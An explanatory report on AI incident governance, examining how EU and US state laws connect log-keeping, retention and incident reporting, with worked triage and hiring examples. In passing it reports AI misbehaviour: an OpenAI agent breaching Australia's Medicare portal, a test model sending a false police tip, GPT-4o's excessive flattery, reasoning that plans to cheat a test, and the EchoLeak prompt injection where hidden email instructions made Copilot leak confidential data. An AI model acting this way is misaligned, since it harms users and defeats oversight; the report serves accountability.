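# Linking the duty to record with the duty to disclose after high-risk AI incidents

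## Recording, reporting and disclosure duties, and how law can join them

Laws on artificial intelligence place two kinds of duty on the companies that build and use it. A recording duty is a legal duty to record how a company built an AI system or how the system behaves. A duty to disclose requires someone to tell a public authority or the public when something goes wrong. Legislators do not always put the two together. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places them in different chapters. An amendment usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the recording duties in July 2026 but did not set a new start date for the article on incident reports.

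### One incident, five duties

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department uses an AI triage system that ranks new patients by urgency, based on their symptoms and vital signs. One evening it ranks a man with chest pain below several people with minor injuries. He waits four hours and suffers lasting heart damage. The supplier had updated the software the week before, and a nurse had left one field of the man's form blank, but nobody yet knows whether either mattered.

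Recording happens before anyone suspects a problem. The system generates a log, a time-ordered record of what the nurse entered, the rank it produced and the software version then running. Retention means keeping that log for a set period whether or not anything has gone wrong. Preservation begins once somebody knows or suspects that there has been an incident. The hospital and the supplier then suspend routine deletion and leave the relevant software and data unchanged. Preservation is needed as well as retention because the set period may end during an investigation.

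A reporting duty requires the hospital or the supplier to notify a public authority. Public disclosure makes information about the incident available to everyone, whether the company or the authority releases it. The word "disclosure" can mean either, which causes confusion because a supplier can report fully to a regulator while patients and other hospitals with the same software learn nothing.

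### Who holds which data

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current definitions. The supplier in the example is the provider, the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, a person or organisation that uses an AI system in a professional capacity.

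The provider usually holds the design documents, the test results, the history of updates and any complaints from other customers. The deployer holds the patient's chart and knows what the nurse did with the ranking. Either may hold the log, depending on whose computers run the software. If the triage system runs on a large general-purpose model that the provider did not make, a third company holds the model and whatever its safety filters flagged. US state laws would call that company a frontier developer if it trains models using more than a set amount of computing power.

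None of these companies sees the whole incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem across AI generally, with signs of trouble scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and the developers of downstream applications. Automatic monitoring only partly helps. The paper cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents.

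Those who have to judge the incident start with much less information. The regulator, which for high-risk systems in the EU is normally a national market surveillance authority, at first knows only what the provider sends. An independent investigator, whose job is to find causes rather than to punish, depends on a legal right to see other people's files. Transport has such investigators, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that the United States create an agency of this kind for AI. The injured person, who knows most about the harm, knows least about the software and may not even know that an AI system ranked him.

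### High-risk systems and frontier models

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk based on its use or the product involved, not the size of the model. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives medical devices as an example.

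The triage system could qualify by either route, but the reporting duty depends on which one applies. For medical devices, Article 73 of the Act limits the duty to infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The damage to the man's heart would then fall under the separate reporting rules in medical-device law.

Frontier models fall under other rules. California, New York and Illinois regulate their developers directly and require them to report critical safety incidents, which involve dangers such as loss of control over a model. A wrong ranking in one emergency department would almost certainly not qualify. The July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, was a frontier-model incident. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's own rules for general-purpose AI models.

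A frontier model can be part of a high-risk system, such as a triage system. In the EU, the AI Office then supervises the model and a national authority supervises the system. If companies in the same group made both, the AI Office usually supervises the system too.

### Four points at which law can join the duties

The AI Act contains at least a partial version of each of the four joins, so it serves as an illustration here, leaving aside for now when its rules begin to apply.

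The duties to record and to report first connect when records show that a report is due. Under Article 12, as given in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024), high-risk systems must technically allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring the system in operation. At the hospital, a review of the logs might show that patients with one field blank had been dropping down the list ever since the update. The provider would then have reason to connect its software with the man's injury, whereas without the logs his long wait would look like the result of a busy night. Under *Article 73*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, a provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link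 or the reasonable likelihood of one.

The law can make a report trigger a duty to preserve evidence. Article 73 does this in a limited way. The provider must investigate without delay, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. So the supplier in the example cannot reverse the update without first informing the authorities and then announce that the software works. However, the rule protects the system and does not mention the logs, and Article 73 itself no longer forbids the change once the provider has informed the authorities.

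A report can also lead to disclosure of the records. The provider has to cooperate with the authorities during the investigation, and the market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notification. The link between recording and disclosure is clearest where fundamental rights are at stake. If the triage system had ranked patients of one ethnic group lower than others, the market surveillance authority would have to inform the national bodies that protect those rights. An equality body that would otherwise never have heard of the case may then obtain, through that authority, the documentation it needs for its work. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises. It can order access and explanations, enter premises, copy records and question staff. It can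 use those powers without an incident report, so a report may prompt an inspection but is not legally required for one.

If the records are gone, the law can still link the two duties by penalising their absence. Without some such consequence, a supplier whose logs have vanished is in a better position than one whose logs show a fault. The AI Office may order a company it supervises to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, and may fine it for disobeying. It may also fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company submits to an inspection or supplies the information. Courts can achieve a similar result if a judge may infer that the lost records would have counted against whoever lost them.

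### What fails when either duty stands alone

Suppose the hospital's country had only a reporting duty, and the supplier filed a report blaming the blank field. The authority could not tell whether this was correct, because no law had required anyone to create the log needed to check.

A better reporting form would help only a little. The European Commission's draft template asks what went wrong with the system and what the likely cause is, and leaves definitive causes to a later report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions like these may produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows. They also find no agreement on what incident reports are for. Some frameworks call for enough detail to work out causes, but a report could also serve just to flag cases that deserve investigation. If that is its purpose, a report is about as useful as the records investigators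 can get afterwards.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims of Article 73 as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. A bare notification may be enough for quick action, because the authority can warn other hospitals the same day. Accountability is harder to achieve because the company is writing about its own product.

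Experience in other industries gives some support to this worry. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Transport reporting comes with investigative boards that look for root causes, and their findings feed into safety measures. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sectors differ in many other ways.

If the law requires records but not reports, the evidence exists until the hospital deletes it on schedule. Twenty hospitals with the same software update might each see one odd case and treat it as a local mistake. The main argument for collecting reports centrally is that some harms look trivial one at a time and become serious only in aggregate. Without a reporting duty, the supplier can still use the records to repair its product, and the patient may obtain them in a lawsuit, but only if someone already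 suspects the software. The logs also contain sensitive patient data, and researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes recover such data even after an organisation has pseudonymised it. A recording duty that never leads to an inquiry therefore puts patients' privacy at risk and does little for safety.

California's policy starts from the same problem under the slogan "trust but verify". In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued for transparency requirements on companies and independent checks of their safety claims. According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and her co-authors (2026), the state's frontier law follows this plan by having companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and by giving government bodies the power to verify it. They add that California still has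 to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

### Which laws are in force

That Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025 and has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with similar frameworks. In the EU, the rules for general-purpose models already apply, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, but the main duties for high-risk systems do not. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the earlier dates.

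| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices and transparency |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

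Systems already on the market get more time than the table suggests. If the supplier sold the first unit of its triage product before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception. They face a 2030 deadline, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to build into their procurement and contracts. A public hospital may well count as a public authority.

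The start date for incident reports is less certain. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the recording duties, while Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* concludes that providers of systems in Annex I products have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026, two years before they need to keep the logs. However, *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, puts the start of reporting at December 2027 and August 2028, the same dates as for recording.

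The central bank's reading looks stronger. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The transitional rule for older systems also exempts everything now on the market from the whole Act, including reporting, until its design changes significantly after the new dates. The European Commission does not list high-risk incident reporting among the rules it began enforcing in August 2026. If this reading is correct, the AI Act's high-risk rules would not require anyone to have kept a log or to send a report after a wrong ranking at the hospital tonight, although medical-device law might still require a report.

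## What must be recorded, who keeps it and for how long

### What the logs must show

The AI Act's recording duties begin with product design. Article 12 requires automatic logs that make the system's operation traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. The logs must help to identify events relevant to risk and monitoring, as well as any substantial modification. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original compliance assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.

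For most systems, the Act states the purpose of the log but does not list what it must contain. It does not expressly require the triage system's log to include the nurse's entries, the rank or the software version, although a log without them would be of little use. The provider decides what to record, and an authority that disagrees with the decision may not learn of it until after an incident.

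The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance without their active involvement, typically by comparing their faces with a database. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the minimum contents of these logs:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
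- the identity of the people who verified the result.

After a wrongful arrest, an investigator could use these entries to find the image, the watchlist and the officers who confirmed the match. The entries are less useful when the system misses someone it should have recognised. If a camera fails to recognise a missing child, for example, the minimum log need not include the image it failed to match. Requiring that image would have meant storing the face of everyone who walked past.

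The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out further duties for police who use such systems on recorded footage. They must document each use in the police file. When they search for a suspect, they generally need authorisation, which they may request up to 48 hours late. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. The file would still show that a search had taken place, but the images of the people it affected might be gone.

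### Ten years for documents, six months for logs

Under *Article 18*, a provider must keep its technical documentation, quality-management documentation and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. For the same period, it must keep decisions by notified bodies, the organisations that assess some products before sale, and records of any changes they approved. Each member state must also decide how these documents remain available if a provider on its territory goes bankrupt or closes.

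These documents describe the product and how the provider controls its quality. For the triage system, they might show whether the provider had ever tested what happens when a nurse leaves a field blank, but they would not record what happened to the man with chest pain.

An investigator needs the logs for that, and the Act requires them to be kept for a much shorter time. Article 19 requires the provider to keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose and for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, may set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Article 19 has no counterpart to the bankruptcy rule, so a failed provider's logs could be lost even if its manuals are kept.

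Six months is a minimum, and records of a system whose faults take years to emerge may well need to be kept longer. But neither article explains how to work out an appropriate period. Since six months is the only figure in the text, many companies will probably adopt it.

The Digital Omnibus did not change these periods, but it made it less certain who will have to follow them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the Commission may limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for certain regulated products where product law already gives equivalent or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the products and duties. Medical devices are among the products it could choose, so the triage provider does not yet know whether it will follow the AI Act's logging rules or those of medical-device law. The hospital's duty would remain because it is in Article 26, outside that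 range.

The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of the high-risk rules and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The Commission must reflect Articles 12 and 19, among others, but need not reflect Article 26. A factory that operates an AI-guided machine may therefore have no six-month duty to keep logs, even though the machine's manufacturer does.

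### Who controls the log

Providers and deployers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The duty therefore tends to fall on whoever runs the triage software, and the other party may have no logs to keep.

In many installations, the records are split between the provider and the organisation using the system. For example, the provider's servers might record the ranking while the hospital's network records what appeared on the nurse's screen. The provider could delete its part after six months and the hospital could keep its part for a year, and both would have met the minimum. An investigator who arrived in month eight could find out what the nurse saw but not how the software had produced it. Even when both parts still exist, they may be hard to match, because neither article requires the provider and the hospital to use the same patient codes or synchronised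 clocks.

The gap is wider when the triage software relies on another company's general-purpose model. That company is not the provider of the triage system, so Article 19 does not require it to keep the text the software sent to the model or the warnings from its safety filters.

The amended Article 25 partly remedies this by requiring the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. A careful provider could use this agreement to make the model company keep its logs for as long as the provider keeps its own. However, the article does not mention retention, and a small medical-software company may have little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

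Formal control of the logs may also make little difference in practice. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems. They may also have nobody who knows how to retrieve the logs. Article 13 should help a little, because the provider's instructions must explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. It would help more if the contract named who holds each part of the log and set one deletion date for all of it.

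### What the draft European standard adds

A technical standard may answer some of the questions that Article 12 leaves open. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, is drafting one called *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1). CEN sent the draft to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026 and can still change it. It plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, which would give companies about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. If the Commission then cites the standard in the Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

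The draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur. This matters for the triage system, where the important fact may be that a patient's oxygen reading fell but his rank stayed the same. The provider must use its risk analysis to choose which events to log, and must keep reassessing that choice.

If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft also requires the provider to keep the logs until it is possible to identify and attribute the harm. Damage to a patient's heart is irreversible, so if doctors typically needed a year to link such injuries to the software, keeping the logs for six months would not be enough.

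This rule is better than a fixed number of months but harder to follow, because the provider has to estimate in advance how long discovery will take. If its estimate is too short, it may never learn what it deleted. CEN also wrote the draft mainly for providers, so the hospital could still delete its part of the log after six months.

The draft also defines traceability narrowly. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A triage system could pass that check and still rank patients badly if the version placed on the market was faulty.

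The European draft refers to an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes the international draft as covering routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Its logs include error codes, failed operations, retries and the steps taken to recover. ISO/IEC 24970 gives companies little guidance on how long to keep logs, because it reserves long-term storage for those that regulation or other law requires them to keep.

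### General-purpose models and the US state laws

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must keep the relevant information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. This information includes the chain of events, the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, any failure of the safeguards, and related patterns such as near misses. Signatories must also keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release.

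Five years is ten times the minimum for high-risk logs, but it applies to different material. The five-year rule covers what a company gathers once it is tracking an incident, not ordinary usage logs that nobody has yet connected with one. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days and learns of an incident in the third month could follow the rule and still keep, for five years, a file that contains none of the conversations.

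The US state laws focus on the documents that frontier developers publish. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, which contains the final text of the state's RAISE Act, lets a developer redact a published document for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. California's SB 53 has the same rule.

New York originally planned a stronger duty, which National Law Review describes as keeping unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, developers would also have had to keep their materials in enough detail for regulatory review and an independent audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that lawmakers then replaced much of the text with wording similar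 to California's. The change shortens the retention period for any model that stays in use. If a developer redacts a document in 2027, the fixed five-year period ends in 2032, even if the model is still running.

Illinois kept the longer period for one type of record, the unredacted audit report, which a developer must retain while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law as the first in the United States to require large developers to hire independent auditors. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the audits begin in 2028.

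| Rule | What the company keeps | Minimum period | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality documentation | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs under its control | 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Information gathered on serious incidents | 5 years | Now, for signatories |
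| California, SB 53 | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Unredacted versions of published documents | 5 years | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Unredacted audit reports | Deployment plus 5 years | Audits from 2028 |

Neither New York's text nor California's contains a general duty to log what a model does in use. A developer could therefore report a critical safety incident on time and have no record of the model's behaviour to support its account.

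New York law could create such a duty indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that does not follow its own framework. If a developer promised in its framework to keep usage logs for a year, the state could enforce that promise, but the developer decides whether to make it.

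### What an AI agent's ordinary logs leave out

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting on its surroundings, for example by browsing websites, running code or making purchases. Recording is harder for an agent than for the triage system because many of the relevant events happen in other companies' software.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies the records an investigator would need by starting from the possible causes of an incident. Some causes lie in how the developer built the agent, such as poor training data or a badly written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Others come from the task and its surroundings, such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions. The rest are errors the agent makes during the task, such as overlooking a warning.

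To tell these causes apart, they recommend that developers and deployers keep complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and every other component. These records include the user's request, web page content, the model's written reasoning and its final actions. Times, session codes and version numbers connect the entries. The other components matter because an agent also contains scaffolding, ordinary code that passes information between the model and its tools. If the scaffolding cuts off an error message, the model's own log may show a sensible decision based on incomplete information.

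Even a complete activity log can leave out relevant information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log records what appears on the screen but may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data-collection policy in an earlier session. They therefore want developers to record how the agent gained access to each tool, what information the tool had about the user, and the tool's state before, during and after use. For a shopping agent, this would include the contents of the basket. Sometimes only the user has this information, so the developer has to ask for it.

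The developer also needs a history of changes to the model and the scaffolding. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. No one could learn this from conversation logs, because the changes took place in training.

In the EchoLeak case, also from 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Public advisories described the attack but omitted the details that would explain why the assistant complied. Ezell and colleagues point out that an outsider would need the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change history of Microsoft's defences. Those records would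 also let the outsider judge whether the fix was adequate.

The recommendations are persuasive as a list of what could matter, but Ezell and colleagues did not test them on a set of real investigations to see which records identified the cause. A model's written reasoning needs particular caution as evidence of why the model acted. It can show that the model planned to cheat on a test, but it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

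Article 12 would require some of this for an agent in a listed high-risk use, such as recruitment. An agent that books holidays would normally be outside the high-risk rules, and which records are kept would depend on its developer's own policy. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it.

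### How long is long enough

Records help only if they still exist when someone knows to look for them. Let *D* be the delay between a decision and the discovery that something was wrong with it, and *A* the time that the company then needs to stop routine deletion. If the company keeps each log entry for a period *R*, the entry for that decision survives only if

*R* > *D* + *A*.

Suppose an employer starts using an AI system on 1 January to screen job applications. It receives 300 applications a month, and the system's logs are deleted after six months. The system marks down people with career breaks, which puts women at a disadvantage. On 1 October, an employee compares the results for men and women, and the employer switches the system off. The employer takes another month to find the logs and stop the deletion.

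By 1 November, the employer has lost all logs from before 1 May, which covered 1,200 of the 2,700 applications. The logs for the other 1,500 are probably enough to show that the system was biased, but not to identify which of the earlier applicants it rejected because of a career break. To keep all the logs, the employer would have needed a retention period of just over ten months.

The result is worse if the fault did not last. Suppose the provider unknowingly corrected it in a routine update on 1 April. Every log from the biased period would be gone by November. The surviving logs would show a system that treated men and women alike, so an investigator who relied on them would clear it.

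Nobody knows *D* in advance, and it varies from case to case. If half of all hiring faults take more than nine months to discover, a retention period based on the typical case will lose the earliest records in about half of them. A regulator therefore has to plan for slow discoveries. The right period also depends on what the system is used for. A hospital may notice a dangerous triage error within days, whereas a rejected applicant seldom learns how the employer treated anyone else.

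This is a good argument for the AI Act's flexible test, under which the retention period must be appropriate to the system's purpose, and against treating six months as the normal period. California employment law is already much stricter. Since October 2025 the state's civil rights rules have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. An employer that followed those rules would still have had every record in the example.

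For agents the sum is less favourable. With a 30-day default, someone has to discover the incident and stop the deletion within a month. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard initial period that the developer extends if an investigation becomes necessary. In riskier settings, such as when an agent has access to a user's accounts, they suggest longer storage from the start. Extending the period after discovery reduces *A*, but it cannot help when *D* alone exceeds the initial period. Longer storage from the start can help in that case, provided the developer has correctly predicted which uses are risky.

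### The privacy objection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts organisations from keeping everything for years, even though these calculations favour doing so. Under its storage limitation principle, in Article 5, an organisation may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as is necessary for the purpose of processing it. The GDPR does not set a number of months, so the organisation has to justify the period it chooses.

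The objection is strong in the hiring example. The logs contain people's employment history and perhaps information about illness or pregnancy. Most of the 2,700 applicants will never need an investigation, but a data breach could expose all of them. The longer the employer keeps the logs, the greater the temptation to use them for something else, such as training another system.

Under the amended text of the AI Act on EUR-Lex, data-protection law, including the GDPR, continues to apply. An employer that keeps logs for six months can point to a clear legal duty, but one that keeps them for two years has to show that the system's purpose makes this necessary. A cautious lawyer might well advise deleting the logs on the first permitted day, because the risk of keeping data too long is easier to see than the risk of deleting it too soon.

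The Omnibus sharpens this conflict in discrimination cases. To check for bias, a provider may exceptionally use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions. Under Article 4a, it must delete those data when it has corrected the bias or when their retention period ends, whichever comes first. Correcting the bias can therefore trigger the deletion of the data that revealed it. A provider that expects a legal claim may have separate grounds for keeping the data, but Article 4a has no express exception for incidents.

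A copyright lawsuit in the United States shows how broad a demand for records can be. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI, and they feared that evidence was disappearing as users deleted their ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those of chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

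The order affected users of ChatGPT's free and ordinary paid versions, almost none of whom had anything to do with the lawsuit. It did not cover business customers on the Enterprise plan or those with zero-retention agreements. In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's general duty to save new data. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved and to keep preserving data from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified.

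Critics of long retention see the case as a warning that a company cannot guarantee deletion once a court wants the data. This is a fair point that also applies to safety logs, because a record kept for one purpose can become evidence for another. But the order was so broad partly because nobody could tell in advance which chats would matter. A retention rule with a known period, limited contents and notice to users would at least let people decide what to type, though a court could still extend the period later.

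### Pseudonyms, separate custody and crash recorders

One way to reduce the conflict is to replace names in the logs with codes and store the key elsewhere. This works fairly well for the hiring system. An analyst can compare the scores of men and women without knowing who they are, and the employer needs the key only if it has to contact the people affected.

Pseudonymised data are still personal data under the GDPR as long as someone can reconnect them to individuals, so storage limitation still applies. Replacing names with codes also does little to hide who is described in free text. A CV that lists three employers and a village school may identify its author without a name, and a long conversation with a chatbot can reveal even more.

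In the OpenAI case, Wang ordered the company in November 2025 to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million chats after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that almost all of the chats were irrelevant, but Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The decisions show that a court may accept the removal of identifying details as a protection alongside confidentiality rules, but they do not show that nobody could identify the users.

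Another option is separate custody, in which an independent body or a separate department stores the logs and the people who run the product cannot read them. OpenAI did this internally with the chats it had to preserve, keeping them in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. An outside custodian would better protect the logs from misuse and from alteration by the company itself.

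However, separate custody limits who can read the data, but the data remain just as sensitive, and a custodian that served hundreds of companies would be an attractive target for hackers. The draft international standard that VDE describes would let a third party have logs only if it can guarantee secure storage and eventual deletion. An outside custodian may not be possible for the sensitive data used in bias checks, because Article 4a bars other parties from receiving or accessing them.

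Cars use a method that stores less data. An event data recorder continuously overwrites its record of facts such as speed and braking, and saves a short period only when something triggers it, like a sudden change in speed or the release of an airbag. The EU requires these recorders in new cars but bars them from storing the last four digits of the vehicle identification number, which would identify the individual car. The threat to privacy is small because the recorder keeps no permanent record of most driving.

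The method works only if the trigger comes soon after the cause and the recording goes back far enough to capture it. This has been difficult even in cars. US rules originally required five seconds of data from before a crash. In December 2024 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, raised this to 20 seconds because five were often too few to show how the driver had tried to avoid the collision.

A triage system could similarly save the full log whenever a doctor overrules a ranking or a waiting patient suddenly deteriorates, and delete the rest after a few weeks. This would probably have saved the log for the man with chest pain. It would miss a patient who collapsed a month after the hospital sent them home, unless the hospital linked the collapse to the first visit in time to save the log.

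A triggered recorder would hardly work for the hiring system. Nothing sudden happens when a biased system rejects an applicant, and each rejection looks like any other. The bias shows up only when many ordinary decisions are compared, and the recorder discards those.

Rules for automated driving suggest a compromise. Under a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping, a car must also record each time the automated system switches on or off or asks the driver to take over, whether or not there is a crash. These entries are brief and accumulate over months of driving. An employer could similarly keep full applications for six months and, for several years, a short coded entry for each one with the date, software version, score, outcome and applicant's sex. The short entries would have revealed the bias and shown when the update removed it. They would not have shown that career breaks were the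 reason, because an investigator would have to run the original applications through the old version of the software to establish that.

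## Which events must be reported, and how soon

### From a log entry to a report

In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a legal deadline that runs from discovery would have made little difference.

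Before an authority hears of an event, a person or a monitoring program has to detect something unusual. The company becomes aware of an incident when someone responsible understands what the signal means. Staff then classify the event by comparing it with the legal definition. If it qualifies, the company sends a first report and adds to it as the investigation continues.

Reporting laws usually limit only the time for submitting the report. Suppose a company takes 60 days to detect an incident and another 10 to classify it, and the deadline starts after classification. With a 15-day limit, the authority may not hear about the incident until day 85. A 72-hour limit would save 12 days, whereas detecting the incident in half the time would save 30.

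Logs speed up detection only if somebody checks them. A busy system produces far more entries than staff can read, and automatic monitors search for patterns their designers expected. In a log, a false police tip may look like any other web form the model filled in. The first person to notice the harm is often outside the company, such as a police officer or a patient's doctor. The US agencies responsible for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cyber security (CISA) therefore advise developers to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, as well as monitoring their agents (*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.

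### Serious incidents involving high-risk systems

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), an AI incident or malfunction counts as serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
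- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters for the triage system, which can harm a patient only through what the staff do with its ranking. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many other terms vague or undefined, and that companies have criticised this. The Act does not specify how bad an injury must be to count as serious. The category for fundamental rights does not mention seriousness, so read literally it could include a single unlawful rejection by a hiring system.

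In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) notes that the Act does not define "incident" and does not require reports of incidents as such. A fault that harms nobody and infringes no rights therefore normally does not have to be reported, even if the logs look alarming.

The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, took comments until 7 November, and was still presenting it as a draft in May 2026. Companies should treat the draft's interpretations as provisional until there is a final version.

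Article 73 requires a provider to report immediately once it has established that its system probably caused the harm. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the duty to report begins as soon as the provider or deployer suspects that the system was the cause.

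Disruption of critical infrastructure and any "widespread infringement" must be reported within two days. A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several member states. The two-day limit may therefore apply before any harm has occurred.

The triage case shows how the dates could work once the rules apply. Assume the system is high-risk only because of its use, so the exception for medical devices does not apply. On 1 March the hospital's doctors realise that the ranking led to the man's heart damage. Article 26 requires the hospital to tell the provider immediately and then the authority, but the hospital does not contact the provider until 8 March. On 12 March the provider finds in its logs that patients with a blank field have been dropping down the list since the update. A causal link is now reasonably likely,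 so the provider must report at once.

If the logs had been inconclusive, the outer limit would have applied. It would have expired on 23 March if counted from the provider's awareness, or on 16 March if counted from the hospital's. It is unclear from the words "where applicable" when the hospital's awareness starts the provider's reporting period.

Under Article 73, a provider that is short of time may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. This matters because companies tend to wait until they understand what happened. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal and took a month to tell the government. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Under Article 73, an unfinished investigation does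 not excuse such a delay, but the article sets no date for the complete report.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

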